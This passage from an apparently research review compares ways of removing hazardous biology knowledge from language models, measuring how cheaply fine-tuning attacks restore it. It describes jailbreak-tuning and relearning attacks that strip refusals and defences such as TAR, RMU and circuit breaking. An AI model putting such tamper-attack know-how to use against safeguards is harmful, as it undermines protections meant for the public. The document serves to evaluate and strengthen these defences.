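The recovery ratio is 0.1, so the treated model has kept a tenfold head start. The best result that removing knowledge alone could achieve is a model as ignorant as one that never saw any virology. In the last column, even that model needs only 2% of the original virology text and 0.02% of the cost of training a whole model. Read without the recovery ratio, these other two measures would make complete ignorance look like a poor safeguard.

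### When an attack fails

Experiments often end before the model reaches the target. If every attack in $A$ has failed after using a budget of $B$, the researcher knows only that $C(t) > B$. The 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment are such a lower bound.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that different attacks would probably recover more knowledge from their models, so the true cost could be well below $B$. A successful attack sets a firm upper bound on the true cost, because later discoveries can't raise the cost of an attack that already works.

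Lower bounds also limit what a recovery ratio can show. In the invented example, suppose the treated model had still been below the 60% target after 300 million tokens. The ratio would then be more than 1.5. If the never-trained model had also missed that target at 300 million tokens, the ratio could have any value, and the experiment would need a larger budget or a lower target.

### How the score changes the answer

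The choice of target can determine which methods seem to work. At the lowest learning rate in Rosati and colleagues' experiment, the RMU model had reached 55.8% after 510 steps and the RepNoise model 46.8%. If the target is 50%, the attacker has recovered the knowledge from the RMU model but not from the RepNoise model, whereas if it is 60%, the attacker has recovered it from neither.

The choice of metric also affects how quickly a model appears to recover. Lee and colleagues measured loss when they made a model unlearn Korean and accuracy when they made one unlearn multiplication and division. Loss falls gradually as the right answer becomes more probable, while accuracy on a question changes only when the right answer becomes the most probable one. A model can therefore make substantial progress in relearning before its accuracy changes.

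Some papers report the gain, which is accuracy after the attack minus accuracy before it. Xiao and colleagues warn that gains are hard to compare when methods start from different accuracies. A method that barely lowers accuracy leaves little to regain, so its gain is small. They saved their models at many points during unlearning and attacked all of them. Their method still did better when they compared pairs with almost the same accuracy before the attack.

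A treated model can also resist relearning because it no longer works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning and measured how much unlearning had changed each one on hazardous and ordinary text. The RMU version had changed mainly on hazardous text, and the attack raised its accuracy by 27 percentage points. The versions with large changes on ordinary text regained little, because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Reports of recovery cost should therefore include a score for general ability before and after the attack.

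Multiple-choice scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. An attack that taught a model only to choose the longest option would meet any target up to 46% on the WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues used three models to find guessable questions, and these models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer options. On the 405 questions that all three got right, the unfiltered model scored 73.3%, compared with 43.2% on the rest.

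A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that models can learn to use such clues during training. They had another model rewrite biology papers so that the facts were wrong, then trained filtered models on the result, hoping to reduce their knowledge further. The models' scores on the hazardous biology questions often rose instead. False statements can't teach the right answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the texts made the models better at guessing from the way the questions and options were written. Some of the knowledge that a relearning attack appears to recover may also be better guessing.

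The opposite error is also possible, since a filtered model might score low only because it has seen few multiple-choice questions about science. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from which they had removed the hazardous biology. Both models gained about 2 percentage points on the harder questions. The filtered model stayed well behind, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain its low score.

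### Weak attacks and TamperBench

Researchers who choose the attacks on their own defences have little reason to spend months looking for one that breaks them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TAMPERBENCH*, a common set of tests, to replace these choices. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences.

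Hossain and colleagues tested nine attacks. Eight fine-tuned the model, two of them using only harmless text, and the ninth manipulated the model's internal representation of the prompt. For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings, with learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-3}$ and runs of up to 1,024 steps. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which gives higher scores to answers that are compliant, specific and convincing. They took the highest score among the trials that lowered the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%.

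That last condition excludes attacks that severely damage the model's capabilities. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. It complied with almost any request but could no longer give much help.

All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. The most effective attack on 14 of them was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model on harmful examples that all contain the same jailbreak phrasing. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples did almost as well, with an average of 0.82 compared with 0.84. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to attack as 8-billion-weight models from the same families.

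The added defences helped very little. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from not answering in the requested format, but TAR still reached only 24% with another grader that ignored the format.

Hossain and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. They deliberately limited an attack to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data, and tuned a defence called Booster against it. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every defended model in the experiment scored 0.82 or more.

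These experiments tested whether models keep refusing harmful requests, not whether they lack the knowledge to answer them, so none of the scores is a recovery cost for removed knowledge. TamperBench also searches for the highest score within a capped budget, whereas $C(t)$ is the smallest budget that reaches a fixed score. Its method of searching many settings for each model and discarding attacks that ruin the model can still be used to measure $C(t)$.

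Hossain and colleagues justify the project on the grounds that defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred. They take this from a review by Casper and colleagues, but the review gives the claimed resistance in examples and only the confirmed resistance in steps. With a batch size of 16, ten thousand examples make 625 steps, which is not far from what outside testers have confirmed. Some of the gap may therefore come from the change of unit.

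The case of TAR suggests that a developer's own tests can overstate recovery cost. Its developers described it as the first method to withstand the attacks they considered, which ran for up to 500 steps, but Rosati and colleagues needed about 66 steps to bring a TAR model back above 60% on WMDP biology. Developers of leading open-weight models seldom report any figures that others can check. Casper and colleagues knew of only one case, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in which the developer of such a model had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

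## What it takes to teach a model that never learned the material

The recovery ratio divides by the cost of teaching a model that never learned the material, so that cost has to be measured first. Researchers can measure it on a model whose developer kept hazardous texts out of pretraining, because an attacker who fine-tunes that model has to supply the knowledge rather than uncover it. If the cost is low, an attacker could restore the knowledge at low cost even after an unlearning method had removed all of it.

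### A model trained without the hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained one model with 6.9 billion weights on unfiltered text and several more on filtered versions of it, using 550 billion tokens for each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion made up an annealing phase, a final stage in which developers switch to better, more specialised text. Half of this final text was web pages, and most of the rest was academic papers, Wikipedia and examples of questions and instructions. The researchers deliberately included a lot of science, because the unfiltered model had to know some biology for the filter to make a difference.

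The filter's first stage was its list of 6,178 key terms. On labelled test documents, the list caught 98% of the relevant ones, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The second stage, the small classifier, was trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It rejected a flagged document if it gave any passage more than about a 1% probability of being hazardous.

The strong filter did not use the classifier and removed every document that the list flagged, 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the annealing phase. The weak filter worked the same way in the main phase but used the classifier in the annealing phase, where it removed 4.96%. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

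The table gives scores before any attack. Random guessing scores 25% on all three tests. The biology questions are the ones that other models could not guess from the options alone, except in the second row, which uses the version that rates each answer separately.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
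| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

The filtered models score close to chance on the second test but 9 or 10 points above it on the first. That gap may reflect a little knowledge of the subject, or general biology knowledge that helps rule out wrong options. The unfiltered model scores only 43%, so an attacker who brought a filtered model up to that level would still have a model that gets most of these questions wrong.

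### Giving the papers back

The relearning attack used the 24,453 papers of the forget set, which include the papers behind the test questions, so the right answers were somewhere in the attacker's text. O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack four times, changing all the weights in two runs and training only a small set of added weights in the other two.

"Deep Ignorance" plots the models' accuracy during the attack but doesn't state a final score. It reports that the filtered models resisted for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Filtering looks strong next to those alternatives, but the attack was small compared with pretraining. It used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining, and about the same share of the arithmetic operations, since the model size was the same.

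O'Brien and colleagues call this "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning. They expect good text to be harder to get than computing time, because somebody who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more for very little money. The runs they report all use the same learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Given how much the learning rate mattered for TAR, a wider search might have found a faster attack.

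The main comparison was with circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model. One version added latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance. Before any fine-tuning, these models did about as well as the filtered ones, scoring slightly lower on the multiple-choice questions and slightly higher when each answer was rated separately.

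Fine-tuning on text as harmless as Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. Siddiqui and colleagues saw the same pattern in their image classifiers. Training on ordinary text can restore suppressed knowledge, but it can't teach virology to a model that never learned any.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to manipulation of their activations, but it added little or no resistance to fine-tuning.

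In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute that missing knowledge explains the advantage of filtering. Their reason is that, in a short attack on the released models, they could make that advantage disappear or reverse without changing either model's knowledge.

### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

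The cost of teaching a model a subject it never learned also depends on how thoroughly the developer kept that subject out of the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026) studied this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology.

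A document filter discards whole pages, which is imprecise for medicine because about 77% of the pages contained some medical tokens. The filter flagged 18% of the pages, and only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. It therefore removed a lot of nonmedical text and still left medical passages scattered through the rest.

A token filter picks out the medical words and phrases within each page. Rathi and Radford tested two forms. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but training never adjusts the weights to predict them. Token removal also takes them out of the input by replacing each one with a placeholder. For the same loss of medical ability, both forms reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

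The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, but their results in subjects outside biology and medicine held up. Their written answers also showed little medical knowledge. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media. The document-filtered model correctly listed contaminated food, but also several wrong causes.

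Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did, using the learning rate that reached that point fastest for each model. They ran the same attack on a model treated with RMU. The table shows how many tokens the filtered models needed at 1.8 billion weights, compared with the RMU model, and the recovery ratio RMU would have against each of them.

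| Never-trained model | Tokens needed, relative to RMU | Recovery ratio of RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times | 0.67 |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 times | 0.33 |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 times | 0.08 |

RMU is the same method in every row, but its recovery ratio falls from two thirds in the first to less than a tenth in the last. Comparison with the document-filtered model makes RMU look better than it is, because that model's training data still included a good deal of incidental medical text. Token removal produces something closer to a model that never encountered the subject, but it may remove slightly too much. A model without medical training would still have seen words such as "fever" in novels and news reports, and a token filter may remove some of these too. Researchers who publish a recovery ratio should therefore state how they filtered the comparison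 model's training data.

The same experiment shows that a score taken before the attack can mislead. The RMU model started with about three times the medical loss of the token-removal model, so it seemed to know far less medicine. Most of that difference disappeared within a couple of fine-tuning steps, while the filtered models improved gradually.

Document filtering beat RMU by a factor of only 1.5 here, but it beat circuit breaking by a factor of more than ten in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. The unlearning methods and model sizes differ, but the subject probably matters too. Medical knowledge is spread over most of the web, while knowledge about dangerous pathogens appears in a small share of documents, and a keyword list can catch nearly all of them.

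### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

The best-known number from Rathi and Radford is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for token removal at the largest model size. The calculation doesn't involve an attack, so the number doesn't measure how much token removal multiplies an attacker's costs.

To calculate the slowdown, they take a filtered model that used an amount of computation $C_f$ in pretraining, and measure its loss on medical text. They then estimate $C_b$, the amount of computation at which an unfiltered model would reach the same medical loss. The slowdown is

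$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model that had one 7,000th of the computation. In these experiments, the amount of text grew in proportion to the number of weights, so computation grew with the square of a model's size. The equivalent unfiltered model would therefore have about

$$\frac{1.8 \text{ billion}}{\sqrt{7{,}000}} \approx 22 \text{ million}$$

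weights. For document filtering, the slowdown is only about 30, which corresponds to an unfiltered model with roughly 330 million weights.

The slowdown compares pretraining runs that start from random weights. An attacker starts from the finished model with 1.8 billion weights, which already reads and writes English and knows a fair amount of biology. The slowdown therefore measures how little medicine that model knows at release, while the fine-tuning results measure how quickly it learns medicine afterwards. Token removal is more than 200 times as strong as document filtering by the slowdown, but the fine-tuning attack needed only about 9 times as many tokens against token removal as against document filtering.

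The slowdown is still useful for comparing filters. For example, Rathi and Radford found that delaying filtering until 40% of the way through pretraining made it about ten times less effective.

### How the cost changes with model size

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, as a share of pretraining computation. This was true of every method, and the share fell fastest for RMU. By this measure, filtering becomes less effective as models get larger, although it seems to become more effective when measured by the slowdown, which grows with model size.

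As models get larger, filtered models fall further behind unfiltered ones in medicine, because the unfiltered models learn much more of it. Yet catching up takes a smaller fraction of pretraining compute, because larger models also learn more readily and their pretraining compute rises steeply.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) gives the absolute numbers for a similar experiment, which also used medicine and the same collection of web pages. The document filter removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens. The table shows how many tokens of PubMed text each model needed to reach the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed. The last column assumes 20 pretraining tokens per weight, which is about the ratio used in the experiment.

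| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Suppression during pretraining | Document filtering, share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 | 0.006% |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 | 0.003% |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 | 0.001% |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 | 0.0005% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of tokens needed to teach the material after document filtering fell slightly, while the pretraining text grew about ninefold. As a share of the pretraining text, the tokens needed therefore fell by a factor of about twelve. The attacker's computation rose about sevenfold, because each token takes more computation in a larger model, while pretraining computation rose more than eightyfold.

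A filtered model with 1 billion weights made up for the missing medicine after training on 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. O'Brien and colleagues used 3,000 times as much text and describe their models as still resistant to relearning. The gap is too large for model size alone to explain, and much of it probably comes from how recovery was measured. Loss on PubMed articles depends on every word, including a journal article's stock phrases and layout. The unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so a filtered model that picks up journal style from a few papers can match its loss while still knowing less medicine. WMDP questions test particular facts, so journal style helps little with them.

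Suppression can raise recovery cost above that of a model that never learned the material. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on filtered text but, every 50 steps, took one step of gradient ascent on highly medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The largest model then needed about 20 times as many tokens to recover the knowledge as the one with document filtering alone, with little damage to its general ability. Applying RMU to the filtered model after pretraining increased the tokens needed by less than half.

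But the advantage of suppression shrank in a longer attack. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning up to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, the suppressed model matched the token-filtered model on medical questions. Even the 2.09 million tokens needed to match the unfiltered model's loss are only 0.01% of pretraining. Suppression can make the missing subject harder to learn quickly at first, but nobody has yet made learning it take long compared with pretraining.

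### Why general ability limits the cost

Pretraining teaches a model far more than any one subject. To learn from a virology paper, a model needs grammar, some chemistry and cell biology, and a sense of how scientists report results. Suppose it costs $G$ to train this general ability and a further $K$ to teach the hazardous subject to a model that already has it. Training a model with both from random weights then costs about $G + K$. An attacker who starts from a filtered model pays only $K$, because the developer has already paid $G$.

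Removing the subject perfectly forces the attacker to bear all of $K$ but none of $G$. The developer could impose any of $G$ only by leaving out general ability as well, and nobody would want the resulting model. This is why teaching the subject to a model with no knowledge of it can take far fewer resources than pretraining.

General ability may also lower $K$. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English web pages, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in those pages. They warn that filtering might stop improving with scale, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses, or from a few examples in a prompt.

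A model with 13 billion weights that learned only from text published before 1931 provides a harmless example. According to *Introducing talkie*, it could write simple, correct Python programs after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although no text in its training mentioned a digital computer. It did far worse than models trained on web data, but fine-tuning seems to have closed much of the gap on one test. The version described in *talkie-1930-coder* was fine-tuned on 100,000 records of software engineering work and then solved 4.48% of a set of real programming tasks. A counterpart pretrained on web text and fine-tuned on the same kind of records solved 5.75%, according to Featherless' *talkie web coder*. However, 100,000 records is a lot of teaching material, and both scores are so low that the test may have been too hard to tell the two models apart.

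*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that leaving certain viral data out of a biological sequence model's training also gave little lasting protection, because fine-tuning could efficiently restore the missing ability.

But general ability helps more with material a model can infer than with specific findings. A model that understands cell biology can work out a good deal about how viruses behave, but it has to read somewhere which of four mutations a laboratory observed in a particular experiment. Fine-tuning is a slow way to teach such facts. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models learn new facts much more slowly than facts consistent with their pretraining, and that learning new facts makes a model more likely to invent others. *The Future of Facts* (2026)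 also cites earlier research, which suggests that fine-tuning may mostly teach a model to bring out what it already knows.

This helps to explain why unlearned models recover so much faster than filtered ones. Fine-tuning is good at bringing out facts that unlearning has only hidden, but it has to teach those facts to a filtered model. The same point also suggests that $K$ is largest for subjects that consist of many separate, unguessable facts, and smallest for subjects that mostly follow from what the model has already learned. A funder could reasonably expect more from knowledge removal in the first kind of subject.

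### Precise knowledge and toxic behaviour

Filtering has worked less well against tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content. These models did not consistently withstand fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could still elicit harmful behaviour. Maini and colleagues had already found that such filtering sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. They suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

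O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of tendencies but not of precise knowledge. A scientific fact appears in a small number of documents, and a model that has read none of them has no other way to learn it. Being insulting takes no special knowledge. The model learns the words from harmless contexts, and learns how people treat each other badly from novels and news reports. In the terms used above, $K$ is close to zero for insults, because an attacker only has to get the model to use abilities it already has. O'Brien and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet tested it by filtering both knowledge and tendencies out of the same model.

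An experiment by Rathi and Radford fits this explanation. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. This model knew almost no medicine, so it could hardly have relied on medical knowledge to recognise the subject. They argue that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That would not work for toxicity, where the words are familiar and only their use is harmful.

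The document-filtered model did much worse. It refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, perhaps because it had seen enough medical language that the subject did not stand out. But small models trained with token filtering were poor at distinguishing branches of medicine. So a developer who filtered out all of virology might be able to teach a model to refuse the whole subject, but not to refuse questions about dangerous viruses while answering those about vaccines.

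## How close removal methods come to a never-trained model

A method that removed knowledge completely would have a recovery ratio of 1. A developer might try to reach this by training the treated model until it behaves exactly as a never-trained model would. Lee and colleagues tested this idea under ideal conditions, where the developer already has a never-trained model to copy. The treated model matched its behavior almost perfectly, but an attacker could still recover the knowledge much more easily than by starting from the never-trained model.

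In one version of the experiment, a model with 100 million weights learned English and Korean from a billion tokens of each. A never-trained model of the same design learned from the English text alone. The researchers then used distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). The bilingual model was the student and the English-only model was the teacher. At each position in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token $x$ a probability $p(x)$, and the student gives it a probability $q(x)$. Training lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence

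$$D = \sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. On both English and Korean text it fell nearly to zero, so the student now predicted Korean about as badly as a model that had never read any.

For comparison, they gave the same imitation training to a second student that started from random weights. They then fine-tuned both students and the teacher on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the one that had started from random weights took about as long as the never-trained model. The same thing happened in a second version, in which the models had to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division, and it happened at every learning rate.

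### Changing outputs and changing weights

Before the attack, all three models made nearly the same predictions, so no one could have distinguished them by testing their answers. But their weights differed, and fine-tuning starts from the weights.

A likely explanation is that imitation training changes the weights only as much as needed to change the predictions. It can make a model that has learned Korean match one that hasn't by blocking the last steps between that knowledge and the output. Once the predictions match, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to remove the knowledge behind the block. The student with random weights started with no knowledge of Korean and could learn hardly any from a teacher that had none.

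Many unlearning methods, including gradient difference, train a model to change its outputs. Lee and colleagues conclude that this is probably not enough for robust unlearning, even when the model produces exactly the outputs the developer wants. A better loss function of the same kind would probably not solve the problem. Their models were small, and half of the training text was in the language to be forgotten, far more than the share of hazardous biology in ordinary pretraining. But the argument doesn't depend on the models' size or the share of text to be forgotten, and the image classifiers in Siddiqui's experiments behaved similarly.

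### UNDO: unlearn, add noise, distil

A developer who already had a never-trained model could release it rather than use it as a teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore tried teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Such a model still contains the knowledge, but its outputs reveal little of it, and a student learns only from the outputs. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when given forget-set text.

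Students that started from random weights relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as the never-trained model. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic. The RMU teacher still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division questions correctly, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction had dropped to 62%, compared with 80% for MaxEnt. Students copy their teacher's faults, so distillation works best when the teacher's unlearning already appears successful.

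Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining again. To reduce that cost, the researchers developed UNDO (short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the old weights without discarding them entirely. It has three steps:

1. Unlearn. Apply an ordinary method such as MaxEnt. The resulting model, with weights $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$, hides the knowledge and will serve as the teacher.
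2. Add noise. Make a damaged copy of the teacher, with weights
$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$
where $N$ is a set of random weights like those of a brand-new model.
3. Distil. Train the damaged copy to imitate the teacher on unlabelled pretraining text. Stop when it has regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or when it has gone through all the text once.

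$\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old weights to destroy, and $\beta$ sets the size of the added noise. Most of the comparisons with other methods use $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, which shrink each weight to 40% of its old value and add noise at 6% of the usual starting scale. Setting both to 1 gives a completely random model, and setting $\beta$ to 0 shrinks the weights without adding noise. In tests of many combinations, $\alpha$ had by far the larger effect on both robustness and the compute required.

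The second step damages useful and hidden knowledge alike. The third step then repairs the knowledge that appears in the teacher's outputs, which includes English but not Korean.

To see how far this closes the gap, Lee and colleagues measured the model's performance $P$ on the forgotten subject after an attack, and calculated

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{never-trained}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

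This measure is 0 if UNDO adds nothing to ordinary unlearning and 1 if the model resists relearning as well as a never-trained one. Unlike the recovery ratio, it compares performance after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. For Korean, the measure rose roughly in line with the computation spent on repair, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

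The saving in computation may be smaller than those percentages suggest, because they count training steps and the teacher also has to process every text during distillation. Running a model takes about a third as much arithmetic as training it, so a distillation step takes about a third more than an ordinary step of the same size. 60 to 80% of the steps would therefore need 80 to 107% of the arithmetic.

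UNDO needs fewer labels than filtering, which has to judge every document in the training data, but O'Brien and colleagues were able to label theirs very cheaply. UNDO is therefore most attractive when nobody can build a good filter, or when a developer no longer has labels for the text but can still afford something close to a second pretraining run.

### UNDO on WMDP

The results were weaker on a realistic model. Lee and colleagues took Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion weights, and applied MaxEnt or RMU to the WMDP material, followed by a mild form of UNDO that shrank every weight by a quarter and added no noise. They then attacked the models in seven ways, varying the mixture of texts, the question format and the learning rate, among other things.

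UNDO slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity, whichever unlearning method was applied before it. However, it lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced general ability and resistance to relearning about as well, although UNDO had clearly beaten them on Korean and arithmetic.

Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little in the third step. They distilled on text equal in amount to 0.015% of Gemma's original pretraining data, compared with 20 to 35% in the smaller experiments. They expect that a company with more text and computing power would not have this problem, which is plausible, but nobody has shown it. The experiment also lacked a version of Gemma that had never seen the hazardous material, so it gives no recovery ratio. All the evidence that UNDO can match a never-trained model comes from the small models.

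### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Unlearning a finished model is difficult because nobody knows which weights hold the knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of the network during pretraining to store knowledge of the unwanted subject and deletes that part at the end.

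They tested it by removing biology from a model with 254 million weights that learned from English Wikipedia. Each layer of the model has attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and hidden units, which process each token separately. The researchers reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer for biology. The training procedure then depended on the label of the text:

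- On articles labelled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- On a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- On all remaining articles, training proceeds as usual and any weight can change.

Setting the reserved weights to zero after training removes any biology knowledge they hold. The method is a form of gradient routing. An earlier version blocked the training signal in a way that also disturbed the rest of the network.

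Shilov and colleagues compared the result with three other models. The first was trained on all the data and then treated with RMU. The second was trained on data without the biology articles (weak filtering). The third was trained on data that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which contain a good deal of biology (strict filtering).

The relearning attack consisted of fine-tuning all the weights of each model on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. The measure was how much biology text each model needed to predict biology articles as well as the unfiltered model did. The full training data contained 3.7 billion tokens, of which about 137 million (3.7%) were biology. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures.

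| Model | Steps | Biology tokens in the attack | Recovery ratio against strict filtering | Share of the original biology text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 0.14 | 10% |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million | 0.92 | 62% |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million | 1 | 67% |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million | 1.0 | 67% |

An attacker needs about a seventh as much text to teach the biology to the RMU model as to a strictly filtered model. Selective gradient masking gives the attacker no measurable head start, even though the model's pretraining data included all the biology articles. All step counts are multiples of 25, so small differences, such as the one between weak and strict filtering, may mean little.

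RMU's ratio of 0.14 is within the range of 0.08 to 0.67 from Rathi and Radford's experiment on medicine. The ratio would probably be lower in a larger model, because RMU performed worse relative to filtering as the models in that experiment grew.

### Why relearning took so much text

Ninety-two million tokens is unusually many, two thirds of all the biology in the unfiltered model's training data. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, a document-filtered model with 224 million weights caught up on medicine after only 120,000 tokens, roughly 1/700 of what either filtered model needed here.

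The choice of target probably explains much of the difference, since Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models could catch up partly by learning the style of journal articles. In the Wikipedia experiment, every model had already learned the style of encyclopedia articles, and the unfiltered model had been trained on 137 million tokens of the same kind of text as the test. The attacker therefore had to make up for the biology that the unfiltered model had learned.

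That makes the target fairer, but the two-thirds figure is unlikely to hold for much larger models, which need less fine-tuning as a share of pretraining. Even here, the attack used 5% of the tokens in the original training run, or about 184 million including the ordinary articles in the mixture.

### Is the model only worse in general?

General damage might explain why selective gradient masking resists recovery, since its model was slightly worse on general knowledge than either filtered model. Shilov and colleagues estimate that training an ordinary model with about 5% less computation would have caused the same drop.

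To check whether general degradation explained the result, they repeated the attack on saved copies of the filtered models from earlier in training, chosen to be about as poor on general knowledge as their own model. These copies came from step 8,500 for weak filtering and step 8,000 for strict filtering, out of nearly 9,700 steps. Their model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, and it stayed ahead of the strictly filtered one for roughly the first 100 steps of the attack. General degradation therefore does not explain the whole result.

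The check also revealed a weakness in their model, which improved faster than the weakly filtered one at the start of the attack. The two curves met only later. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that the method had hidden some of the biology superficially and removed most of it more deeply. A ratio measured at a single target may not show this difference. If the attacker had needed only part of the lost knowledge, the ratio against weak filtering might have been below 1.

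The experiment was also limited because the model was too small to give useful scores on WMDP, so the results are based on how well it predicts text. The unwanted subject made up nearly 4% of the training data, which is probably a larger share than dangerous material would be in practice. A developer also has to choose the method before pretraining, as with filtering.

### When the labels are wrong

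A developer has little reason to use selective gradient masking unless it outperforms filtering, which it does when some of the unwanted text is unlabelled. To measure this advantage, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish with part of the Spanish text unlabelled.

A fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, so the model read 144 million Spanish tokens under ordinary training. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. Less than 1% of the information had leaked into the rest of the network. A filter using the same labels would have missed all 144 million tokens, and the model would have learned from them in full. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

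This happens because the reserved weights specialise early. Once labelled examples have trained them on Spanish, an unlabelled Spanish story mostly changes those same weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each part of the network.

The method also damaged neighbouring subjects less than strict filtering did. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the Wikipedia model performed like an ordinary model trained with 38% less computation. The figure was 67% for strict filtering and 7% for weak filtering.

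### A test with up to 5 billion weights

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) applies the same idea to larger models. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. A developer can switch a module on for customers who need the subject, or delete it before publishing the weights.

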